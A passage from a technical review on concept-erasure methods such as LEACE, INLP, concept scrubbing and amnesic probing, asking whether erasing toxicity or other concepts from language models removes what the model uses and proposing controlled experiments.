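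The paper also reports no random-erasure control, but the missing failure counts are a more serious gap. LEACE removes only one direction here, and removing a random one from a working model would probably not cut refusals by 48 percentage points. So if Llama still wrote normally after the edit, the drop is probably not just random damage.

It is also unclear whether the edit erased the concept of politics. With 300 examples and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the formula from He and colleagues sets no useful limit on how well a probe could still detect the concept in new prompts. Yadav and colleagues checked the edit with a linear classifier, whose accuracy fell from 100% to 46% for OLMo and 35% for Llama. Reversing the Llama classifier's answers would make it right 65% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing between two equal groups, although Yadav and colleagues treat accuracy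 near or below chance as a sign of success.

The test setup can produce such a low figure. If LEACE makes the group means equal over all 300 prompts, any small difference left in one part of the data must be balanced by an opposite difference in the rest. A classifier trained on one part will then tend to be wrong on the other. The edit may therefore have worked on these prompts, but only a test on new prompts from both groups could show that it works in general.

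Even a successful edit might have reduced refusals without removing the model's information about politics. If Llama refused political prompts more often than taboo ones, the average hidden states for the two groups would also have differed in how strongly they signalled refusal, and LEACE would have removed some of that signal directly.

All the prompts used to measure refusal were political, so adding one fixed vector to every hidden state might have lowered the refusal rate as much as erasure did. Adding such a vector removes no information, yet it lowered toxicity in GPT-2.

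Yadav and colleagues give refusal rates after erasure only for the political prompts. The political explanation would be much stronger if the edited Llama still wrote coherently and refused harmful requests on other subjects as often as before.

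## Does linear erasure remove the concept or only one way of reading it?

Yadav and colleagues checked their edit with a linear classifier, as researchers usually do after LEACE. If the classifier can't detect the concept, the concept may be gone, or it may remain in a form that linear classifiers can't detect. A language model might still use it in that form, or recover it from tokens and components that the edit didn't change.

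### Four points that LEACE leaves alone

Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state is 1 for praise and −1 for an insult, and the second is 1 for ironic text and −1 for sincere text. Ironic praise (1, 1) and sincere insults (−1, −1) are toxic, while sincere praise (1, −1) and joking insults (−1, 1) are not.

If all four kinds of text are equally common, both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so LEACE leaves every hidden state unchanged. INLP with a logistic probe stops immediately, because no such probe has a lower loss than a constant guess. Yet the product x₁x₂ is 1 for every toxic text and −1 for every other text, so it separates the classes perfectly.

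A small neural network can compute this product with four ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. At these four points,

x₁x₂ = ½ [ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)]

| Text | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironic praise (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sincere insult (−1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
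| Sincere praise (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Joking insult (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The feed-forward network in each layer of a language model contains thousands of similar units, so the next layer could do the same calculation. Even one unit computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is enough to make a linear probe useful again, because its output averages 1 for toxic texts and 0 for the others, although its input averages 0 for both. A ReLU can turn a difference in spread into a difference in means. For example, if a feature is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2 in toxic text and 1 in other text, its ReLU averages about 0.8 in toxic text and 0.4 in other text.

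### How much nonlinear probes recover

Real hidden states retain a lot of nonlinear information after LEACE. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, trained small neural networks to recover gender or race before and after the edit:

| Data | Concept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after LEACE | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | Gender | 100% | 96.3% | 50% |
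| Bias in Bios, encoded by BERT | Gender | 99.4% | 98.6% | 53.5% |
| DIAL tweets | Race | 88.0% | 84.5% | 50% |

The race labels in DIAL record whether a tweet is in African-American English or Standard American English. In all three datasets, the networks kept more than 90% of their advantage over guessing.

In the GloVe experiment, the labels came from the words' positions along a single gender direction, so the concept was linear by definition. Even so, the networks could recover it from the other dimensions. This fits the bias by neighbours that Gonen and Goldberg found.

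These results concern gender and race. For toxicity, the closest result comes from Qwen2.5-7B, where nonlinear probes still detected toxic prompts after mean matching.

### The price of hiding a concept from nonlinear probes

To defeat every nonlinear probe, an edit has to give the two classes the same distribution, not just the same mean. Saillenfest and Lemberger measure the remaining mismatch with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a similarity score, k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical hidden states and near 0 for distant ones. With two classes,

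MMD² = average k within class 1 + average k within class 2 − 2 × average k between the classes

This is zero only if the two distributions are the same. In the four-point example with σ² = 2, the average similarity is 0.57 within each class and 0.37 between them, so MMD² is 0.40.

The method looks for a projection that makes the MMD small. This edit is still linear, so linear edits can defeat nonlinear probes if they remove enough. In the four-point example, deleting the first coordinate leaves each class split evenly between 1 and −1. This makes toxicity completely unreadable, but it also erases the difference between praise and insults.

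Two newer methods use nonlinear edits. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduces Obliviator, which trains a series of encoders that each reduce a measure of statistical dependence between the hidden states and the concept. After this erasure, even the best of several nonlinear probes predicted the concept with close to chance accuracy on all the paper's datasets. With the best earlier methods, accuracy remained 8 to 14 percentage points above chance.

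Simai and colleagues use the same encoder and decoder as in their steering experiments. They train the decoder to rebuild the original hidden state from the erased version and the concept label, so the erased version has to keep everything the label doesn't supply. The table compares the three methods on BERT's hidden states for biographies.

| Edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
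| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| Density matching, 250 of 768 dimensions kept | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Encoder and decoder | about 56% | about 74% |

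The last three rows come from Simai and colleagues, and the others come from Saillenfest and Lemberger. Each team trained its own probes, so small differences between the two sets of rows mean little.

The loss of accuracy after erasure also depends on the model that produced the hidden states. Akbari and colleagues found that erasing gender from the hidden states of a DeepSeek model only mildly reduced accuracy at predicting profession when their method could use profession labels. They suggest that the loss reflects what a particular model has learned, not necessarily a real-world link between gender and profession.

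That can only be part of the explanation, because when two concepts are correlated in the data, completely erasing one must remove some information about the other. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and that 80% of the nurses are women and 80% of the surgeons are men. If the erased states carry no information about gender, a classifier must label the same share q of women and men as nurses. It will be wrong about at least |0.8 − q| of the women and |q − 0.2| of the men. These error rates add up to at least 0.6, so accuracy cannot exceed 70%, even if the original states perfectly identified each person's profession. Similarly, if some topics attract more abuse than others, completely erasing toxicity must remove some information about topic.

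A model may also entangle two concepts more than the data require, so that erasing one does avoidable damage to the other. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure this entanglement by erasing one concept with LEACE and checking how much harder the other becomes to read linearly. They then train a transformation that reduces the entanglement before erasing anything. At similar levels of leakage, this raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy by an average of 21.89 percentage points.

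None of these nonlinear erasure experiments used a language model to generate text from the erased states. Obliviator and Simai and colleagues' encoder output vectors in new coordinates, which the model's later layers were not trained to use. Density matching keeps the original coordinates, but its strong settings delete most of the dimensions. So far, researchers have used nonlinear erasure to protect classifiers, not to test whether a model needs a concept.

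Near-chance probe results also apply only to the probes that the researchers tried. Simai and colleagues prove complete erasure only under ideal conditions, one of which is that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear classifier from detecting a concept without damaging other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, hidden states could carry a concept in encrypted form.

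### When linear classifiers can read the concept again

As the gender leak in BERT showed, a concept can become readable again even if every classifier involved scores its classes linearly. Ravfogel and colleagues measure how much a log-linear classifier (linear scores followed by a softmax) can learn about a concept as

information = log loss of the best constant prediction − log loss of the best log-linear prediction

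The data are log-linearly guarded if this difference is close to zero.

Unlike information in ordinary information theory, this measure can increase when a signal is processed, because the processing may perform a computation that the final classifier could not. In the four-point example, a classifier with four classes and the weights α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1) picks the correct corner with almost complete certainty if α is large. A second linear classifier that sees only the chosen corner can then identify toxic text perfectly.

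A classifier with only two classes can leak much less. Suppose the two groups are the same size and no linear classifier predicts the group more than ε better than chance. Using the classifier's answer to guess the group would beat chance by half the difference between the rates at which the two groups get a given answer, so this difference cannot exceed 2ε. In the experiments with pairs of professions, classifiers for gender were at most two percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common gender. With equal groups, the rates could then differ by at most four points.

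A language model chooses among far more than two tokens, and the chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step. If the choice depends on the erased concept, the text then contains information about the concept, which the model's first layer can recover.

### How the rest of the network can restore a concept

If only one token is edited, later layers can still read the concept from other tokens. Editing every token prevents this, but two tokens can also carry a concept jointly. One hidden state might record that a text is praise and another that it is ironic. Neither predicts toxicity on its own, so LEACE removes neither, and attention can combine them in a later layer.

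According to *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), models can also relearn an erased concept partly from the vectors they look up for input tokens, because existing erasure methods focus on the feed-forward networks. In tests on 18 concepts, editing these vectors as well reduced the accuracy that models regained by up to 33% for existing methods and by up to 50% for a variant introduced in the paper. For toxicity, the vector for a word such as "idiot" presumably contains much of the information by itself.

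Other parts of a network can also compensate for a missing component, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled one attention layer at a time while a language model recalled facts, and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any of them.

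*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined single attention heads on varied text like that used to train models. Many later layers in several models showed self-repair, but it was noisy and incomplete, and the amount differed between heads.

Some self-repair happens because a component that usually holds a word back has less to suppress. *Copy Suppression* (2023) analyses a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of a word when earlier layers already predict it and the word has appeared in the text. Suppose earlier heads raise a name's score by 3 and this head lowers it by 1.5. If a researcher disables the earlier heads, the suppressing head might lower the score by only 0.3, which restores 1.2 of the lost 3 points. The paper measures each component's share of the repair as

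share = (y − x) / (sum of y − x over all later components)

where x is the component's contribution before the ablation and y is its contribution after. If all later components together restored 2 points, the suppressing head's share would be 60%.

None of these experiments involved toxicity, and they disabled components instead of erasing concepts. But if a similar head suppresses insults that earlier layers predict, erasing toxicity from an early layer might weaken both the prediction and the suppression. The output could then change very little, even though the model normally uses the erased information.

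Repair may also explain a result in *LEACE*. Erasing parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time changed its predictions only mildly up to layer 8 and most at layer 11 of 12, although probes read parts of speech best at earlier layers. The paper concludes that the causal effect is concentrated in layer 11. But BERT may depend on parts of speech in many layers, and erasing them at layer 11 may have the largest effect because only one layer remains to restore them.

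### Erasing a concept from every layer

Concept scrubbing is designed to stop later layers from restoring a concept in linear form. *LEACE* introduced the procedure, which works through the model from the first layer to the last:

1. Run labelled text through the model up to the current layer.
2. Fit LEACE to the hidden states there and edit them.
3. Pass the edited hidden states to the next layer and repeat.

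The order matters because editing one layer changes the hidden states in all later layers. If a researcher fitted every edit to the original model and then applied them all at once, the later edits might not suit the changed hidden states. INLP is unsuitable for this procedure because it removes so many dimensions that editing several layers makes the model output gibberish.

The researchers scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models and measured how many bits each model needed, on average, to encode a byte of text (lower is better). As a control, they removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions from every layer. They also tested SAL, the spectral method, and calculated the score of a baseline that uses only token frequencies.

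| Edit | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Random erasure did almost no harm, whereas LEACE more than doubled the number of bits. The researchers see this as strong evidence that the models rely on linear information about parts of speech. SAL had an even larger effect, which they attribute to unnecessary damage to other information.

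The result supports their conclusion, but it doesn't show that the models lost only part-of-speech information. After LEACE, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than the frequency baseline, which ignores context. A model that merely couldn't tell nouns from verbs should do better. The researchers call for tests on much narrower concepts, with checks that behaviour changes in the expected way.

In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) applied concept scrubbing to narrower kinds of grammatical information. They trained one small model to translate English into Japanese and another to turn sentences into logical formulas. Phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects during training, but described indirect objects in the test, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat". The translation model got 47.0% of these test sentences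 right, while one of its subnetworks got 91.4%.

Erasing information about phrase boundaries or grammatical relations reduced the subnetworks' accuracy almost to zero in three of the four combinations of task and concept. The exception was grammatical relations in translation. The researchers conclude that the subnetworks use grammar but also have another solution that doesn't depend on it.

Evidence from single-layer edits is more mixed. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LEACE to erase three concepts from BERT, one layer at a time. Eight of 11 checks confirmed that the effects were specific to the erased concept. Erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy on a logical inference test from 59% to 45.7%, but erasing it at the deeper layers slightly improved performance on average.

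In another test of negation, the check may have failed because BERT could solve the test without the erased direction. This is likelier than the paper's explanation that BERT's starting score of 96.3% left no room to detect a drop, since a score that high can fall a long way.

### Toxic components that training bypasses

Ordinary safety training can make a model's output less toxic while leaving the components that produce toxic words in place. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied this in GPT-2 medium before and after DPO. Each neuron in a feed-forward network has two stored vectors, k and v. For a hidden state x, the neuron adds

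σ(k · x) v

to the model's running total, where σ is a nonlinear function. The vector k determines when the neuron is active, and v determines what it contributes.

The researchers trained a linear toxicity probe with 94% accuracy and found the 128 neurons whose vectors v were closest to the probe's direction. Many of these vectors promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the last hidden state lowered the model's Perspective toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so these vectors could affect the output.

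DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed the model's weights, including the k and v vectors of the toxic neurons. Small changes throughout the model shifted its hidden states, which lowered k · x and made the toxic neurons less active. When the researchers reactivated these neurons, the model became toxic again. They concluded that DPO bypasses the ability to write toxic text rather than removing it.

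A later study confirmed that these components survive but disputed how much they explain. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, took four models that had not had DPO and set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO. If quieter toxic neurons were the main explanation, this should have reproduced most of DPO's effect. The table shows Detoxify scores:

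| Model | Before DPO | Toxic neurons changed | Four groups changed | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

Changing the toxic neurons reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and 2.5% in Gemma. DPO made small changes to the activity of neurons throughout the model. Slightly more than half of them then contributed less along the toxicity direction, and the rest contributed more. Some of the reduction came from increased activity in "anti-toxic" neurons, whose value vector v points away from toxicity.

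Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that had shifted away from toxicity into four groups and changed them all. This matched or exceeded DPO's effect in two models and came close in the other two. The result is partly to be expected, because the groups contain more than half of all neurons and leave out exactly those that had shifted towards toxicity. But it supports the claim that DPO's effect is widely distributed.

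These findings suggest that erasure could undo some of a model's earlier safety training. If DPO works partly by shifting hidden states away from toxicity, a zero projection could remove this shift along with the concept. LEACE would preserve the average shift because it leaves the overall mean unchanged. The projection that undid a third of REPO's improvement in GPT-2 medium may have done so by removing such a shift.

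### The case for linear erasure

A nonlinear probe can find information that a model never uses, so the high recovery rates after LEACE don't show that linear erasure leaves the model unaffected. *LEACE* argues that networks seem to encode many features linearly, so removing the linear part may be enough. This is plausible because each neuron starts by computing k · x, a linear function of the hidden state, and attention also begins with linear maps. After LEACE, each of these linear functions has the same average for toxic and non-toxic text.

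Another argument is that researchers train probes on the edited hidden states, whereas the model's weights stay fixed. The four ReLU units in the earlier example help only if training gave the model those weights. A model that had a linear signal throughout training may never have learned to use a nonlinear one. The biographies experiment fits this argument because erasing gender reduced the bias gap much more with the original profession classifier than with a retrained one.

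For toxicity, the best support comes from REPO, which kept most of its benefit in GPT-2 small when its discriminator was linear. However, this isn't a direct test of erasure.

The defence is weaker if a model has learned several ways to represent a concept. Training can produce both a linear and a nonlinear signal for the same concept, and both self-repair and the grammar subnetworks suggest that models often have alternatives. Linear erasure may well remove the signal a model normally uses, but the concept could remain in another form.

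### What would settle the question for toxicity

The most direct test would be to scrub toxicity from every layer of a recent open model and then check whether the model can still tell insults from polite remarks. Researchers would need to ask it in several ways, including questions answered with neutral labels such as "A" and "B". They should also test linear and nonlinear probes on new texts, both within and across topics.

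If linear erasure stopped the model from recognising insults but nonlinear probes could still detect them, the erasure would have removed what the model uses to recognise them. This conclusion would hold only if the model could still answer similar questions about other subjects. If the model could still recognise insults after erasure, it must have another way of reading or reconstructing toxicity.

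Further edits could help identify that other way. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes a method for testing whether particular attention heads repair corrupted inputs. The method makes a head attend equally to the current token and all earlier ones, so it can no longer select the relevant ones. If doing this to certain heads stopped a scrubbed model from recognising insults, the model had probably been gathering the information from other tokens.

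Researchers could test whether the model was using nonlinear information within a hidden state by replacing LEACE with a larger projection fitted by density matching. This edit would remove more of the information that nonlinear probes can detect while keeping the coordinates that later layers were trained on. If it impaired recognition of insults much more than removing the same number of random dimensions did, the model was probably using information that LEACE leaves behind.

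Training the scrubbed model further would test how easily it can learn another way to recognize the erased concept. *LEACE* mentions the possibility of keeping the edits in place during training, but leaves open whether the model would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly. If a few toxic examples were enough for the model to recognize toxicity again, much of the necessary information would probably have survived the erasure.

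## How can a change in behaviour be traced to the erased concept?

If a model behaves differently after an edit, the missing concept may be the cause, but so may the edit itself, since removing almost anything from a hidden state can do some harm. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a way to separate the two:

1. Check that a probe can predict the concept from the hidden states.
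2. Erase the concept and measure the model's performance on its task.
3. Remove the same number of random directions instead, and measure again.
4. Compare the two losses.

Subtracting the loss caused by random erasure from the loss caused by concept erasure cancels out the original score and leaves

effect of the concept = score after random erasure − score after concept erasure

Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT, which predicted words with 94.1% accuracy before any edit. Erasing coarse parts of speech with INLP lowered accuracy to 61.9%, and random erasure lowered it to 89.7%. About 28 of the 32 points lost can therefore be attributed to parts of speech.

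In the same experiment, a probe found information that the model didn't need for predicting words. The probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet erasing this information improved word prediction by 0.2 points. Elazar and colleagues edited only the last layer, and suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

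### What random erasure can and cannot rule out

The subtraction is of little use when both edits break the model. To erase grammatical relations, INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which left an accuracy of 7%. Removing 738 random dimensions left 12%. The five-point difference is almost no evidence of how much BERT relies on grammatical relations.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated three of the experiments in 2025 and compared INLP with mean projection and LEACE, which remove far fewer dimensions. The table shows the effect of each concept in percentage points. A negative number means that random erasure did more harm than erasing the concept.

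| Method | Grammatical relations | Fine-grained parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | −4.1 | −9.7 | 17.3 |
| Mean projection | 14.5 | 28.5 | 7.2 |
| LEACE | 6.9 | 23.1 | 3.8 |

With INLP, two of the three results would suggest that BERT doesn't use the concept. With mean projection and LEACE, every effect is positive, and the random edits left accuracy above 93%. But mean projection's effects are about twice as large as LEACE's for two of the concepts. Mean projection removes more than LEACE does, so the size of an effect depends on the eraser.

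Another check is to restore the erased information and see whether accuracy recovers. The researchers attached the correct label to each edited hidden state and retrained the final prediction step. For grammatical relations, accuracy returned to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% after INLP, which must have removed other useful information. This check slightly overstates the recovery, because in the original study the labels and retraining also improved an unedited BERT by three or four points.

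Removing random directions can change the hidden states less than erasing a concept does, even when the number of directions is the same. In a version of the experiment where BERT predicted masked words, removing 41 random directions left hidden states with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the originals. After grammatical relations were erased, the similarity was 0.81 with mean projection and 0.89 with LEACE. Some of the extra harm from erasing the concept could therefore come from the larger change to the hidden states.

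This problem is worse for toxicity. LEACE removes a single direction for a binary label, and a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space carries on average 1/4,096 of the variation. Removing that random direction will do almost nothing, so nearly any edit with a visible effect would pass the test. A stricter control would scale the random edit until it changes hidden states as much as the toxicity edit does. Another would erase an unrelated concept, such as past tense, whose class means are about as far apart as those for toxicity.

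### Edits outside the normal range

Even an edit of the right size can put a model into a state that ordinary text never produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose natural hidden states fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. They also found such departures in real models with three common intervention methods, including one that shifts hidden states along the difference between two means.

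Erasure can also produce activations that natural text doesn't. If toxic comments cluster around 9 along some direction and benign ones around 1, LEACE moves both clusters to about 5, where there may be no natural comments. Grant and colleagues call such departures harmless if they don't affect later layers, and "pernicious" if they activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. In the second case, a model might write less toxic text because of this unusual activity rather than because it lacks the concept.

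An edit can produce the expected answer by triggering a pathway that is inactive on ordinary prompts, and checking that edited hidden states stay close to natural ones is not enough to rule this out. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, so the researchers knew exactly which edits got the expected answer by triggering them. On a pronoun task, these edits tended to leave hidden states closer to natural ones than the legitimate edits did.

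Checking activity later in the network worked better. Liu and Chen reran each edited model while holding every later neuron within the range it shows in ordinary runs with the same answer. If the model's preference for that answer then disappeared, the edit had probably worked through abnormal activity. This test identified most such cases when individual neurons left their normal range, but it was unreliable when only their combination was abnormal. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on out-of-range neurons. For one kind of edit in Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30%. These edits replaced or shifted information rather than erasing it, but the same test would work after erasure.

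Two of the researchers behind amnesic probing have since developed an eraser that tries to stay within the normal range. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, start from the assumption that natural hidden states lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. Their method edits each hidden state in many small rounds:

1. Train a small neural network to detect the concept, and find the direction in which its prediction for this hidden state changes fastest.
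2. Find the nearest natural hidden states and the main directions in which they vary.
3. Keep only the part of the first direction that lies within these local directions, giving more weight to those along which the neighbours vary most.
4. Reduce the hidden state's component along the result, but move it no further than a fixed fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.

Like INLP, the method keeps training new detectors, one every eight rounds.

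Avitan and colleagues compared LEACE alone with LEACE followed by MANCE on 13 language models and three concepts: gender, sycophancy and safety. They measured how much better than guessing a new nonlinear probe could predict the erased concept. Each eraser was allowed to reduce accuracy on a related task, such as predicting profession, by at most one percentage point. The probe beat guessing by an average of 19.1 points after LEACE alone, and by 1.5 points when MANCE was applied afterwards.

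A version without the local directions did much worse, which the researchers attribute to leaving the natural surface. But this version also replaced the individual step limits with one fixed step size, so either change could explain the result. The researchers also appear to have chosen each method's best round using the same examples they used to report its score, which would make all the iterative methods look a little better than they are.

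MANCE keeps the original coordinates, so a model could in principle generate text from its edited hidden states. The main experiments only trained probes on those states. MANCE is a promising eraser for the toxicity test, but it won't provide evidence about behaviour until someone has a model generate text this way.

### Does erasure predict the effect of changing the text?

If erasing a concept isolates its influence, the model's behaviour should change much as it does when the concept is changed in the text itself. *LIBERTy* provides a way to check this. GPT-4o wrote medical forum posts from lists of symptoms, then rewrote each post, changing a symptom but keeping the same author and story outline. The reference effect is how much a model's diagnosis (migraine, sinusitis or influenza) shifts between the two versions.

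LEACE estimated this effect by erasing the symptom from the hidden state of the original post. The researchers compared it with a matching method, which looks for similar posts by other patients in which the symptom differs. These are averages for the three models on which they tested LEACE:

| Method | Error (lower is better) | Share of effects in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |
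| Best matching method | 0.29 | 0.79 |

For individual posts, LEACE was no better than guessing which of two symptom changes mattered more, since random ordering would get about half of the comparisons right. It did better at ranking symptoms by overall importance, scoring 0.62, though matching scored 0.86.

There are two likely reasons for the poor result. First, LEACE moves a post about headaches to the average of posts with and without headaches, whereas the rewritten post doesn't mention a headache. Second, headaches and sensitivity to light both often come from migraine, so posts that mention one tend to mention the other. The difference between the average "headache" post and the average "no headache" post therefore includes some sensitivity to light, and LEACE removes part of that too.

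### What else a toxicity label tracks

Toxicity is also correlated with other features of text, such as swearing, topic and dialect. If an edit removes them along with toxicity, any of them could explain a change in what the model writes.

*UNMASK* (2026) measures several such shortcuts in BERT classifiers trained on Civil Comments. Derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" shifted predictions by 67 percentage points, terms for sexual orientation by 49 and frequent use of "you" by 40. Calling the first a shortcut is debatable, since insults are a large part of what people mean by toxicity. The other two are clearer examples, because it isn't toxic to mention that someone is gay or to address someone as "you".

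Annotators can introduce dialect bias into toxicity labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a study in which classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets all flagged African-American English as abusive more often than Standard American English. In another study, annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive. The review also describes a toxicity service that rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, because it scored playful insults among friends as if they were meant literally.

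Paired examples help separate toxicity from its vocabulary, but they may not be enough. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on a set that contrasts questions such as how to kill a Python process with ones such as how to kill a person. On held-out questions from this set, the probes clearly beat a classifier that saw only the text. On prompts from other sources, the advantage was sometimes very small, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

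For toxicity, a useful pair might be "Only an idiot would believe this" and "I was an idiot to believe this", which apply the same insulting word to different targets. Researchers could also fit a second eraser to swearing alone, using only comments people rated as non-toxic. If erasing swearing changed the model's output as much as erasing toxicity did, they would have no reason to attribute the change to toxicity.

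Labels can come from a classifier, as in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*. If the same classifier also scores the output after erasure, a lower score may only mean that the model has stopped producing the cues that classifier detects.

### A full test for toxicity

These precautions extend the earlier proposal, to scrub toxicity from every layer of an open model and test what it still recognises, into a full experiment:

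1. **Fit the eraser on one corpus.** Use human labels, and balance the toxic and non-toxic comments for topic, dialect and swearing. Apply the edits to every token, including those the model writes.
2. **Test recognition on another corpus.** Use new linear and nonlinear probes and the model's own verdicts, with equally difficult questions about something else, such as sarcasm, for comparison.
3. **Generate text from toxic and benign prompts, and report them separately.** An edit could reduce toxicity after one kind of prompt and increase it after the other. Score the text with a classifier that had no part in the labelling, and have people rate a sample. Also ask for a villain's insult, to see whether the model can still write one.
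4. **Check fluency.** Measure perplexity on ordinary text, and count nonsensical replies instead of leaving them out.
5. **Repeat steps 2 to 4 with control edits.** Use at least 20 random edits that match the toxicity edit in rank and size, plus erasers for swearing and for an unrelated concept.

The number of random edits limits how strong the evidence can be. If the toxicity edit were no different from 20 random ones, it would still have the largest effect of the 21 about 5% of the time.

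The three measures of recognition may disagree, so in the table "recognition" means the model's own verdicts. "Avoidance" means the model can still write abuse but doesn't. "Lost" means a larger loss than the control edits caused.

| Recognition | Avoidance | Likely meaning | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | The model doesn't need the erased signal for either | Other layers or signals made up for the loss |
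| Lost | Kept | Avoidance doesn't depend on recognising toxicity | Recognition is just easier to damage |
| Kept | Lost | Avoidance used the erased signal, but recognition has another source | Avoidance is just easier to damage |
| Lost | Lost | Avoidance may depend on recognition | Both depend on something else that the edit removed |

### Why one dissociation is not enough

Two abilities can share a basis even if an edit removes only one of them. Suppose an edited model can't recognise insults but still avoids them, as in the second row. Suppose also that both abilities depend on one shared resource, which the edit reduces from 100 units to 60. If recognition needs 70 units and avoidance needs 50, only recognition fails.

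The shared resource can't explain the opposite case, in which an edit removes avoidance but spares recognition, because any amount large enough for recognition is also large enough for avoidance. If researchers find one edit with this effect and another that removes recognition but spares avoidance, they can rule out a single resource with two thresholds. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and use it to argue that two mental abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

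*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* reports a double dissociation for toxicity, though not between recognition and avoidance. The researchers identified the internal features that raised a toxicity probe's score and those that determined the next token. A model might, for example, read a harassment report that quotes an insult and safely continue with "removed". In Gemma-2-2B, the edits had these effects:

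| Features removed | Toxicity probe's score | Prompts where the next token changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% |
| Only those specific to the probe | 41.3 | 0% |
| Only those specific to the next token | 101.8 | 100% |

The pattern was the same in Llama-3.2-1B. However, the researchers chose each set of features because it contributed to one target and not the other, so some separation was built in. In Gemma, removing the features that contributed to both targets also lowered the probe's score and changed the next token for 38% of prompts. A different next token is not necessarily more toxic. The experiment is good evidence that a probe's score can collapse while the next token stays the same, but the model could still have been avoiding toxicity in a way that the probe doesn't measure.

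### How many prompts are enough?

A real effect can be lost in noise if the experiment is too small. In GPT-2, steering by mean matching lowered the toxicity probability from 0.25 to 0.16. Suppose erasure had the same effect. If each condition uses n different prompts, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.25 × 0.75/n + 0.16 × 0.84/n)

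With 1,000 prompts per condition, the standard error is 0.018, so the fall of 0.09 is about 5 standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 prompts per condition, the standard error is 0.057 and the same fall is only 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2.

Using the same prompts before and after the edit usually helps. Let a be the share of prompts that produce toxic text only before the edit, and b the share that do so only after it. The standard error is then

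√((a + b − (a − b)²)/n)

If a is 0.15 and b is 0.06, the fall is still 0.09, but 100 prompts now put it at 2.0 standard errors.

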